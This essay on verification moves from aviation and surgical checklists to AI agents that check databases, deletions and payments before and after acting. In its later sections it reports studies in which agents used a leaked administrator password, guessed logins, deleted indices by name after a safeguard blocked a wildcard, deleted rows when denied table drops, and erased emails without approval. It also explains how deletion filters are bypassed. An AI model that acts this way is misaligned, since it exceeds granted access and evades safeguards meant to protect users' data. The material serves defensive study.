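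More indicators don't always help. The operators at Three Mile Island had several readings that pointed to the open valve, but they also had dozens of alarms that they had grown used to. The pilots had five other signs of fire that they didn't use. A display can put readings that should agree next to each other and highlight any conflict, so that people don't have to remember to look for it. Somebody also has to fix whatever keeps a reading abnormal. The staff at Three Mile Island had accepted a hot discharge pipe as normal, so they no longer took the heat as a warning.

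## Checklists and second checks by people

Even a well-designed display helps only if people look at it. A checklist is meant to make them look at important readings at a fixed point in the work, whether or not they think they need to. American regulations require airlines to have checklists for starting the engines, taking off, landing and emergencies, and to design them so that pilots don't have to rely on memory.

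### Reading then doing, and doing then verifying

In *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener describe two ways to use a checklist. With a do-list, a pilot reads each item and carries it out before reading the next. With the challenge-response method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. One pilot then reads out each item on the list, and the other looks at the switch or gauge and states its position.

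A do-list suits unfamiliar situations, and airlines use it mostly for emergencies. But if an interruption makes the pilot skip a line, no later step will reveal the omission. The challenge-response method gives the crew a second chance to catch each mistake, and a third if the pilot reading the list also looks up to check.

Crews lose this advantage when they skip the flow and set the switches while reading the list. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) gives an example from one airline's descent procedure. In the flow, a pilot turns on the seat-belt sign, checks the cabin pressure and scans the flight instruments for failure warnings. The list then repeats only the first two. A pilot who goes straight to the list answers every item correctly but never scans the instruments.

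Degani and Wiener found that crews tended to rush long checklists or use them as instructions for doing each step, rather than to check steps they had already done. Some older aircraft had 76 items to check before starting the engines. Crews are more likely to give a short list proper attention, but it won't help them catch a mistake in something it leaves out.

### Answers from memory and expectation

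Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. Their study is evidence of how checks fail, but they did not try to estimate how often each lapse occurred.

On some night flights, pilots took out the checklist card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without taking it from its slot, then recited the items. In busy periods, the pilot flying the aircraft often answered as soon as the other pilot read an item, without looking at the control. Some pilots who read out the items never looked up to check their colleague's answers.

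Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered accordingly. A pilot who has seen a switch in the same position on thousands of flights may glance at it and see what they expect.

In 1988, Delta flight 1141 crashed shortly after takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. The voice recorder shows that the crew went through the checklist, but when the second officer read out "flaps", the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second, too little time to check the handle, the dial and the light.

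Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the value they see instead of answering "checked" or "set". The Delta reply already stated a value, but the first officer could give it without looking because he knew the expected answer. A value that nobody can predict exactly, such as the fuel in each tank, is better evidence that somebody looked. Degani and Wiener also advise pilots to touch or point to each control, which directs their eyes to it.

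Some checklist items fail because they come up too early. In one incident report, an aircraft at Denver had not yet received its fuel when the crew reached that item, so they put it off. They then had to rely on memory, which the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary. They remembered the fuel about ten minutes after take-off and had to turn back. According to the report, fuel arrived after the preflight checklist on about three-quarters of the airline's departures from Denver.

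### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Dismukes and Berman studied how crews carry out these checks on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from the written procedures, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight.

| Where the deviation occurred | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
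| Monitoring the aircraft and each other | 391 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The most common checklist deviation (48 cases) was skipping the flow, in which pilots set the controls before reading the checklist, and instead doing each item as they read it. In 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking, before looking or incorrectly. One captain, for instance, answered "On" for an air supply that was off. In another 42 cases, pilots left out all or part of an item, worded a reply wrongly or failed to announce that the list was complete. In the remaining cases, pilots started a list at a bad moment (31), recited it from memory (17) or forgot to call for it (13).

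Crews caught forgotten checklists far more often than skipped verifications. When a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of 13 cases, but somebody corrected a skipped required verification in only 1 of 113. A forgotten checklist is easier to notice because it leaves a pause in the routine, while failing to look at a switch leaves no trace if the switch happens to be in the right position.

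One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so the crews' error rate was probably well below 1% per opportunity. The figures therefore don't mean that the crews were careless. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence, though 44 of them left the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as a wrongly configured system.

Berman's observations are also limited because he judged whether pilots were looking at an item from the direction of their heads, and there was no second observer to compare his judgments with. He also couldn't tell whether a crew had missed a deviation or noticed it and decided to let it pass, so pilots probably noticed more than 18% of them.

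Lapses in using checklists can be fatal. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (2008), Dismukes and Berman count 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error was the main cause. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

### Helios Airways flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with 121 people on board. Its cabin pressure selector was set to manual instead of automatic. Nobody adjusted the valve that lets air out of the cabin, so it stayed partly open as the aircraft climbed. The pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

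The Hellenic Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) traces the setting to a test for air leaks earlier that morning, which required the manual position. The last step in the maintenance instructions was to return the aircraft to its "initial condition", followed by three specific actions. Resetting the selector was not among them. The engineer apparently left it in manual, and the pilots then missed it three times:

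1. **Preflight procedure.** The first officer sets or checks the controls from memory. This procedure typically has 40 to 80 steps. A light reading "MANUAL" should have been visible, but it was green, a colour that doesn't usually signal a problem.
2. **Before Start checklist.** One item covered both air conditioning and cabin pressure. The last word of the required reply, "SET", stood for eight separate actions. Many pilots told the investigators informally that they checked only two altitude settings before saying it.
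3. **After Takeoff checklist.** The first item was cabin pressure again, but at this stage the pilots were also retracting the wheels and flaps, watching the climb and talking to air traffic control.

About five minutes after take-off, a horn sounded because the cabin pressure was too low. On the ground, the same horn means that the aircraft isn't configured for take-off. The crew briefly disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, but they kept climbing and apparently didn't put on their oxygen masks, so they seem to have mistaken the horn for the take-off warning. They probably lost useful consciousness about 13 minutes after take-off.

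A memory chip in the pressure controller confirms that the system was in manual mode. It is less certain what the pilots did during the checks, because the voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight. The airline's checklist required the reply "Set", but nobody knows whether either pilot said it or where they were looking.

The Board attributes the missed checks partly to the first officer, whose training records mention difficulties with checklists. But Boeing had acknowledged in 2002 that it was receiving more reports of crews setting the pressure panel incorrectly, so one pilot's weaknesses do not fully explain the problem. The Board also concludes that the manufacturer's checklists should have listed the selector's position explicitly.

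Boeing had revised the After Takeoff checklist two months before the accident, but Helios had not yet adopted the change. According to the Board, the revision added the switches that control the cabin's air supply but not the mode selector. A crew using the revised checklist might therefore still have missed the same mistake.

### Surgical checklists

Hospitals adopted checklists partly because of aviation's experience with them, and they can measure the effect more easily because complications are far more common than air crashes. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. Among other checks, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud, and counts the instruments and sponges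 before the patient leaves the room.

The researchers compared more than 7,600 patients from before and after hospitals adopted the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the same year could have contributed. The checklist was also meant to improve communication, and a team that has just talked through an operation may work better together even if the checklist uncovers no mistakes.

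Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the province-wide adoption of surgical checklists. They used health records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

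Samples of this size are large enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the one Haynes and colleagues found but, by a rough calculation, not a reduction of up to nearly a fifth. A reduction that small would still be valuable, though three months of data could not distinguish it from chance.

Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, argued in an editorial that the likeliest explanation was that staff had not really used the list. The Ontario hospitals reported their own compliance, and the title of an article in The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, reflects his doubts. His explanation is plausible, because a nurse can tick every box after the operation has started. A pooled analysis of international studies found that teams used the checklist in only 75% of operations.

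But people could use Leape's argument to excuse almost any disappointing result unless somebody independently measures how the list was used. The hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study didn't follow every item either, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*, and their results still improved. Ontario also started with much lower rates of death and complications, which left less to prevent, although the two studies counted complications differently.

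Later evidence mostly favours the checklist, though its effect on deaths is less certain. A meta-analysis of seven studies by Bergs and colleagues (2014) found about 40% fewer complications and 23% fewer deaths, but it did not include the Ontario results. In a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments introduced the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The checklist seems to help when teams adopt it with training and support, but simply ordering them to use it may achieve little.

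### When a second person adds a second check

Both kinds of checklist rely partly on a second person noticing what the first has missed. The chance that both miss the same mistake is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Here $A$ means the first person misses a mistake and $B$ means the second person misses it. The last term is the chance that the second person misses a mistake the first has missed. If each person independently misses one mistake in 100, both will miss one in 10,000. If hearing the first person's answer makes the second overlook half of the mistakes the first missed, both will miss one in 200.

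Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and they compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says something like "Two millilitres, is that right?", so the second nurse only has to agree.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 (1%) of those got an independent check, while 92.5% got a primed check and the rest got an incomplete check or none. Among the 3,563 doses, the researchers found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors.

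In one study, errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. They may have chosen to check when something looked wrong, or those who checked may have been more careful in general. The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work.

Rank also affects whether a second person speaks up. In Dismukes and Berman's study, captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. The observations don't show whether first officers noticed fewer mistakes or were more reluctant to mention them. In earlier simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots of both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the mistake was too minor to mention.

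Still, having no second person to check can be worse. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 stopped at 35,000 feet because the wing tanks had run dry, while the centre tank still held plenty of fuel. Under the airline's procedure, one pilot carried out the climb checklist alone. He had interrupted it to deal with the flaps and a radio call, and apparently never switched on the centre tank's pumps. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet.

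At the retailer, an engineer who asks a colleague, "Can you confirm that orders_test is unused?" may prime the colleague to agree. It would be better to ask which databases in the Frankfurt account have had no queries in the past 90 days. The colleague should answer from their own console, because two people who read the same faulty screen will make the same mistake even if they think independently.

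### Tests that a tag cannot replace

Safety rules require people who repair machinery to test whether the power is off, rather than rely on a tag reading "Power off". In the United States, the lockout rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers machines that could start unexpectedly during repairs. A worker shuts the machine down, disconnects its energy sources, padlocks the disconnecting switches and releases any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe. The worker must then verify that the machine is isolated before starting the repair.

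In OSHA's sample procedure, the worker tests whether a locked-out machine still has power. The worker makes sure that nobody is in danger, presses the start button and then returns the control to "off". If the machine starts, the worker may have locked the wrong switch, or the machine may have a second power supply. The tag would look the same whether or not the machine had power. OSHA warns in its rule that tags don't physically hold a switch in place and may give people a false sense of security.

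A machine's failure to start is weaker evidence that its power is off than a voltage test, because an open safety guard or a faulty start button can also keep it from starting while its wiring remains live. For electrical work, OSHA therefore requires a qualified person to test the parts for voltage, in addition to the start-button check.

The tester itself can fail, though. If it shows no voltage, either the circuit is dead or the tester is broken, much as the dark lamps at Fukushima could mean several things. NFPA 70E, an American standard for electrical safety at work, deals with this by requiring a test of the tester:

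1. Test a source known to be live, to confirm that the tester detects voltage.
2. Test the circuit that is supposed to be dead.
3. Test the live source again, to confirm that the tester didn't fail in the meantime.

If the tester responds in the first and last steps, a lack of response in between is good evidence that the conductor has no voltage. A tag shows only that somebody meant to disconnect something at some point. The test covers only the conductors the worker touches, and only at that moment. The padlock is still necessary because it keeps others from restoring the power afterwards.

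The retailer's agent could test its log search in the same way. Before searching for "orders_test", it could search for the name of a database known to be in constant use. If that search returns an empty list, the log doesn't identify databases by these names, and an empty result for "orders_test" wouldn't show that the database is unused.

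## Checking the state before an action takes effect

A test search like this takes one extra query, but an agent may not run it unless its instructions or harness require it. There is little evidence on what agents check without being told to, and most of it measures how much they read, not whether they read the thing they were about to change.

### How often agents look first

Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, analysed nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline*, she found that from early March 2026 the agent read about a third as much code before editing as it had previously. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) reports that in late January it read 6.6 files for each file it changed. Both articles describe the same analysis of one set of logs, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.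 *IDE-Bench* (2026) reports between 1.7 and 5.3 reads per edit in its own tests. A high ratio doesn't show that an agent read the file it edited, since it can read five files and then edit a sixth.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) classified about 3,000 logged events in which coding agents read, searched or wrote technical documentation. The researchers never saw an agent check the code against the documentation.

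*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) measured checking more directly. Agents worked on planning tasks with exact rules and had enough calls to query the current state before every action of the shortest solution. An attempt ended if the agent tried an action whose precondition didn't hold. Agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with a violated precondition. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, whereas the best model that wrote out a complete plan in advance solved 78%.

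Acting without checking the state wasn't always a mistake in these tests, because the tasks were fully predictable and a model that kept track of its own moves didn't need to check. The violations suggest that the agents often lost track of their moves. Also, at least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is several generations old.

The closest evidence on deletions comes from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), which gave small open models risky tasks on nine database systems. One system, Valkey, has numbered databases and starts every connection in database 0. The researchers kept the live data there and told the agent so. With an unrestricted account, 57 Valkey trials ended in permanent loss. In 38 of them, an agent cleaning up staging sent a command to erase everything without first switching to the staging database. Switching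 would have saved the live data in 23 of those trials, but in the other 15 the agent used a command that erases every database, whichever one is selected. These figures don't show how often agents check, because they leave out the trials in which nothing went wrong.

Stronger models can miss a dangerous target too. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) took scripts that users had asked agents to run and replaced them with malicious ones. The attacks succeeded 81% to 84% of the time on average across 12 frontier models. When an attack succeeded, the agent had either run the script without reading it or read it and not stopped.

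### Refusing an action that cannot work as written

Althoubi studied the simplest kind of check, which inspects an action as written and needs no second model. He fixed the correct effect of each action before anything ran, so that every trial could be classed as a success, a clean failure or a silent failure. The checker can admit an action, refuse it, or abstain when the evidence is unclear, in which case the action goes ahead, perhaps with a warning. A checker that refuses everything never causes a silent failure but is useless, so Althoubi measured both how many actions got through correctly and how many admitted actions failed silently.

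For shell commands, he took 1,986 valid examples for 482 programs and made four invalid versions of each, for 9,930 commands in all. The invalid ones had broken syntax, a program that didn't exist, or an option the program didn't accept. As noted earlier, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the option test, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help texts.

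Althoubi then let the checker abstain on one ambiguous kind of option. False alarms fell to 7.0% and the checker caught as many errors as before, but none of his invented errors used that kind of option, so the test couldn't show whether abstaining makes the checker miss errors. Four in five of his test commands were invalid, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. His solution is to block a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and to warn about a doubtful option.

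The edit study compared ways of telling software which part of a file to change. Althoubi decided on the intended result, then moved or reindented the code, as happens when a file changes after it is read but before it is edited.

| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
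| Quotation, accepting similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The figures for line numbers come from shifting the code by one line. Exact quotation was safe partly because the software did not pick a match when the quoted text appeared more than once. When Althoubi had it use the first match, about 2% of edits went silently wrong. Accepting similar text was much riskier for edits that changed several places at once, 39.3% of which went silently wrong.

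His own tool, Robust-Apply, accepts similar text only if the match is close and clearly better than the second-best match. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but its strictness meant that it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for the looser method. When it refuses an edit, the agent has to read the file again and write a new one.

Althoubi invented all of these errors, and he tried the checkers on only 51 commands and edits from a real model, all of them valid. The study therefore shows which formats are safe when something has moved, but not how often agents face that situation.

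This kind of check also can't stop a valid command that would do harm. The deletion request at PocketOS had the right syntax and a real volume identifier, so it would have passed. A check could have stopped it only by comparing that volume with the one the agent was supposed to work on.

### Checking the target of a deletion

A well-formed request to delete orders_test can still go wrong. The agent's credentials may be for the Dublin account when the engineer means the Frankfurt one, the returns service may be using the database, or a colleague may start writing to it after the agent has checked.

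| Check | Wrong account | Database already in use | Writing starts after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the identifier and read its properties | Catches it if the agent knows the right account | Catches it if the properties include recent use | Misses it |
| Preview what the deletion will remove | Catches it if the preview names the account | Catches it if the preview shows recent rows | Misses it |
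| Delete only if the version is unchanged | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Type the database's name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Use a token that works only in Frankfurt | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |

Several databases can share a name such as orders_test, so the agent looks up the database by an identifier such as db-4471, which should belong to only one. It reads the properties stored with the identifier, such as the account, the owner, the last query and the newest restorable backup, and compares them with the engineer's request. If the engineer wrote only "the unused test database", the agent has nothing to compare the account with and should ask which database the engineer means.

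A preview shows the effect of an action without making it permanent. Many databases can do this with a transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. The agent opens a transaction, runs the deletion, counts what was deleted and cancels the transaction. Kaya and colleagues found that this works for deleting rows on all four relational databases they tested, but that only PostgreSQL and SQLite could bring back a deleted table. MySQL and MariaDB delete a table permanently at once, so an agent that tried to preview the deletion would destroy the table. Even PostgreSQL can't delete an entire database inside a transaction, so the retailer's agent would have to list the tables instead, with each table's row count and the date of its newest row.

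*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes prototypes that work out the result of an action, compare it with the permitted result, and save it only if the two match. Otherwise, the original state stays as it was. This is safer than relying on the agent to request and interpret a preview, though somebody still has to specify the permitted result correctly.

Previews also make human approval more useful. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a system can require approval for an exact shell command but can't infer from the command which files it will delete. A person who approves "delete everything in this folder" may not know what the folder contains. At the retailer, the engineer could decide more easily if the request read "Delete db-4471 in Dublin, 3 tables, last row written 11 minutes ago".

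The properties and the preview can both go out of date before the deletion. A conditional write, like the price condition for the scanner order, prevents the agent from acting on outdated information. The service gives each record a version number that rises with every change. If the agent reads version 17, it asks the service to delete db-4471 only if the version is still 17. The service performs the check and the deletion as one indivisible step, so the record can't change between them. Web services have a standard way to do this. The request carries the expected version in a field called If-Match, and the server returns code 412 if the version has changed.

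Exact quotation in a file edit works on the same principle. But the version has to cover whatever matters. If it rises only when somebody changes the database's settings, a new row from the returns service won't stop the deletion. The monthly reporting job won't stop it either, because it reads the data without changing it. And if the agent has chosen the wrong database, a check that its version is unchanged will still pass.

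Typed confirmation, which makes the caller repeat the target's name, interrupts a habit in people, but a model can copy the name without looking at anything. Kaya and colleagues' results on two search databases illustrate this. By default, Elasticsearch blocks the use of a wildcard to delete every index whose name matches a pattern, while OpenSearch allows it. When agents had an unrestricted account, Elasticsearch blocked 14 such deletions in 13 trials. In 12 of those trials, the agents then deleted or emptied the same indices by name. The indices belonged to staging, so nothing important was lost, but the rule didn't change the agents' plan. Asking for a fact that the agent can learn only by looking, such as the date of the newest row, would probably work better.

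A restricted token can block a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. If the retailer's token works only in Frankfurt, the Dublin deletion fails with an error. How much a restriction helps depends on whether it covers the operation that does the damage. Kaya and colleagues compared unrestricted accounts with accounts that followed the vendors' advice on minimum permissions. On Valkey, the share of trials that permanently lost original records fell from 11.1% to zero, because the restricted account couldn't run the commands that erase everything. On PostgreSQL it stayed at 4.9%, because the restricted account could still delete rows. When agents lacked permission to empty or drop a table in PostgreSQL or MySQL, they sometimes deleted its rows instead. The researchers chose to measure permanent loss after seeing their first results, and all the models were small, so the comparison of permissions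 is more useful than the rates themselves.

Agents also tried to log in with credentials they hadn't been given. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. In 106 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, the agent saw the password in a tool result, and in 24 of these it used the password. Most of the 24 involved a change that the user had asked for but the agent's account wasn't allowed to make. In one task, agents tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases rejected every attempt. A restricted token therefore protects the retailer only if the agent can't find credentials that allow more access.

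### Choosing which stored facts to check

Before a deletion, an agent may have dozens of stored notes in its prompt, most of them irrelevant. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the notes the plan depends on and checks those. The program removes or changes one note at a time, keeps everything else the same, and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the plan depends on that note. The program then checks facts about the system with read-only queries and asks the developer about intentions. It corrects the stored note, has the agent plan again, and checks the new plan before anything runs.

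In their example, a note says that a branch of a code project is unprotected, but the branch has since become protected. Relying on the outdated note, the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. After the program corrects the note, the agent opens a request for review instead. For the retailer, removing the note "orders_test no longer in use" would probably make the agent drop its plan to delete the database, which would mark the note as one to check.

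On 150 coding cases with corrupted notes, the agent got 93.3% right with StateWise and 38.7% without it. The researchers wrote the cases to contain the problem that StateWise solves, so the gains in everyday use would be smaller. They also examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept using outdated information. A model proposed these cases and the researchers checked the cited passages, so the count only roughly indicates how often this happens.

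The method needs an extra round of planning for each note it tests. It can also miss a false belief that two notes support, because removing either note alone leaves the plan unchanged.

### A decision gate that returns doubtful actions

*Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper from October 2026, presents JevAct, a gate between an agent's proposal and its execution. For an action that would change a record, it works as follows:

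1. The agent proposes a call, such as cancelling a flight booking.
2. Code compares the call with earlier tool results, for example to see whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours.
3. A second model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. It gives a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and the gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
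4. If the code finds a violation or the answers break the policy's rule, the gate discards the call and tells the agent what is wrong. Otherwise the call runs.

The agent can revise a call at most twice, after which its next proposal runs without a check. This limit keeps the gate from putting a customer in an endless loop, but it would be a bad rule for deleting a database, where the last step should be to refuse the call or ask a person.

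The researchers tested the gate on airline and telecom tasks from tau2-bench and ran each task three times. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all three runs.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| Airline | GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
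| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Airline | gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% | 44.0% |

All eight models improved on the telecom tasks, but these gains are weak evidence about checks on an action's target. Agents failed in telecom mainly by giving up too early, and the gate had an additional check for that. It listed the troubleshooting steps the agent hadn't tried. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. On the airline tasks, where the gate checked only changes to bookings, four of six models improved and two got worse. There are only 50 airline tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points. On a third benchmark, which tests sequences of tool calls, all nine models improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

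A further airline test with GPT-4.1 measured the parts of the gate separately. The agent completed 50% of tasks without the gate and 72% with it. The code checks alone reached 68%, and the second model's questions alone reached 57%. When the gate sent back every change once, whether or not anything was wrong, the rate stayed at 50%. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the checks found, and mostly from the code that read the records, though each task was run only once. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, sending back calls at random helped as much as the full gate, which suggests that a second attempt was enough to produce the gain.

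The gate also catches only the errors that its questions cover. Of 101 incorrect calls that the researchers examined, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer wanted. A gate built from the retailer's policy might check whether a backup exists and whether the database is a test database, but the Dublin orders_test could pass both checks and still be the wrong database.

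### Checks in the prompt, the harness and the service

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Before you delete a database, confirm the account and the last query." It can refer to things that are hard to express in code, and such instructions sometimes work very well, as when one sentence led Nakayashiki's agents to recheck the right note. But the model may ignore the instruction, or it can be lost during a long session. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails without approval. The user blamed the agent's summary of its conversation history, which had left out her instruction to wait.

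A check in the harness doesn't depend on the model's memory, but the harness has to detect dangerous calls. The criteria in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) cover many forms of deletion, including database statements sent through a command-line program, "terraform destroy", "docker system prune" and a file search with the option "-delete". They exclude a deletion command that the agent only quotes or writes into a script. If the agent later runs that script, a harness that checks only the command line will find the script's name but not the deletion command.

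Kaya and colleagues tested a filter that checked statements against a list of forbidden patterns before the database ran them. It stopped every mass update in their set, partly because they had written the updates and the patterns together, but it stopped none of the statements they had written to get around it.

Every request goes through the service that holds the data, whichever program sends it, and only that service can combine a comparison and a write in one step. But the service has no information about what the user intended. When Kaya and colleagues ran a staging clean-up against live data, neither the restricted account nor the forbidden patterns stopped it, even when used together, because deleting rows was a permitted operation. The service can enforce "this token may not delete databases in Dublin", but the prompt or the harness has to specify that the engineer meant Frankfurt.

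*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first looking for any account the agent can access that can delete both the data and its backups, and separating those powers before changing prompts or filters. It also recommends testing the restriction to confirm that the ordinary account is refused, the account with extra rights can do the intended job, and related destructive actions remain blocked. The retailer could run this test on a database created for the purpose.

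An agent whose unsafe action is simply refused may try another unsafe action. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low. But the agents that deleted rows when they couldn't empty a table behaved similarly. A refusal should therefore include an explanation of what was wrong with the action, and the harness should also check the agent's next attempt.

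### When a check is worth its cost

The expected gain from a check is the loss it prevents minus what it costs:

$$G = p\,d\,L - c - (1-p)\,f\,r$$

- $p$ is the chance that the signal the agent relies on is wrong in a way that would cause harm
- $d$ is the detection rate, the share of such cases that the check catches in time
- $L$ is the loss if the action goes ahead
- $c$ is the cost of running the check
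- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the check flags
- $r$ is the cost of a false alarm, such as the time an engineer spends on it

Suppose $p = 0.01$, $d = 0.9$, $c = \$0.05$, $f = 0.07$ and $r = \$2$. If deleting the wrong database would cost the retailer $10,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $90. Running it costs 5 cents, and false alarms cost about 14 cents on average, so the expected gain is about $89.81. If the action could waste only $5, the check prevents an expected loss of 4.5 cents, for a net loss of about 14 cents. With these values, a check is worth running when the possible loss exceeds about $21.

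The false-alarm rate matches that of Althoubi's more cautious checker for shell commands, and the other values are invented. The chance of a harmful error is especially hard to estimate. *InfraBench* (2026) reports three destructive file-system actions in a review of 515 trials of infrastructure agents, but warns that these counts are not a calibrated risk rate. The retailer could base a first estimate on its own records of deletions that someone had to reverse.

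The loss depends on the system as well as the mistake. Cassandra, one of the databases in Kaya and colleagues' tests, saves a copy by default before it empties or drops a table. In 62 of 432 Cassandra trials with an unrestricted account, protected records were lost at first, but the researchers recovered all of them within seconds. A copy is less useful if nobody notices the loss for a month, but where a reliable copy exists, most of $L$ comes from the interruption, and fewer checks are worth making.

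The detection rate should count only harm that the check prevents. If the check stops one deletion but the agent then removes the same data another way, the check has detected the error without preventing the harm. The same is true if the agent sees the warning and continues.

Detection also falls towards zero if the check reads the same faulty source as the original signal. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent proposes to delete a copy of an orders database. The monitoring service reports no active queries, although three are running. Querying it again would return the same zero, so $d$ would be 0. A check that always matches the signal also raises no false alarms, so the formula reduces to a loss of 5 cents per check. The network logs and the database's own status report both show connected clients. If either source would reveal nine in ten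 such errors, checking it before an action where a mistake costs $10,000 would still be worth about $90.

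## Checking the result before the next step

The retailer's agent should back up orders_test and confirm that the copy can be restored before it deletes the original. If the agent goes ahead when the backup service has only returned "started", and the backup then fails, the data is permanently lost. If the agent had checked first, it could easily have repeated the backup.

On their own, agents don't reliably check the result of one step before taking the next. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules while an agent works, describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash looked up some experiment results, wrote a file and stopped without opening it. The agent broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, mostly by writing without checking, though some of the rules were about reading before a write.

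### When a payment times out

Suppose the agent tries to pay €240 for the barcode scanner and the request times out. The retailer may pay twice if the agent tries again, but the shop may never receive the money if the agent gives up.

Looking up the payment doesn't always show whether it went through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations in which a look-up can return "not found".

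| What happened to the first payment | If the agent pays again | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It failed and cannot take effect later | One payment | No payment |
| It is still in progress | Two payments | One payment |
| It went through, but the list is out of date | Two payments | One payment |

A retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect, or if the service guarantees that a repeat won't count twice. Services usually provide this guarantee through an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. The first request must include the key, because a key sent only with the retry has nothing to match. Services may delete old keys, so a retry a week later may not be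 protected.

### A wrapper that checks before it retries

Mansoor and colleagues combined keys with a postcondition check in a wrapper, a small program between the agent and its tools. It would handle the payment as follows:

1. It computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time, and sends the payment with that key.
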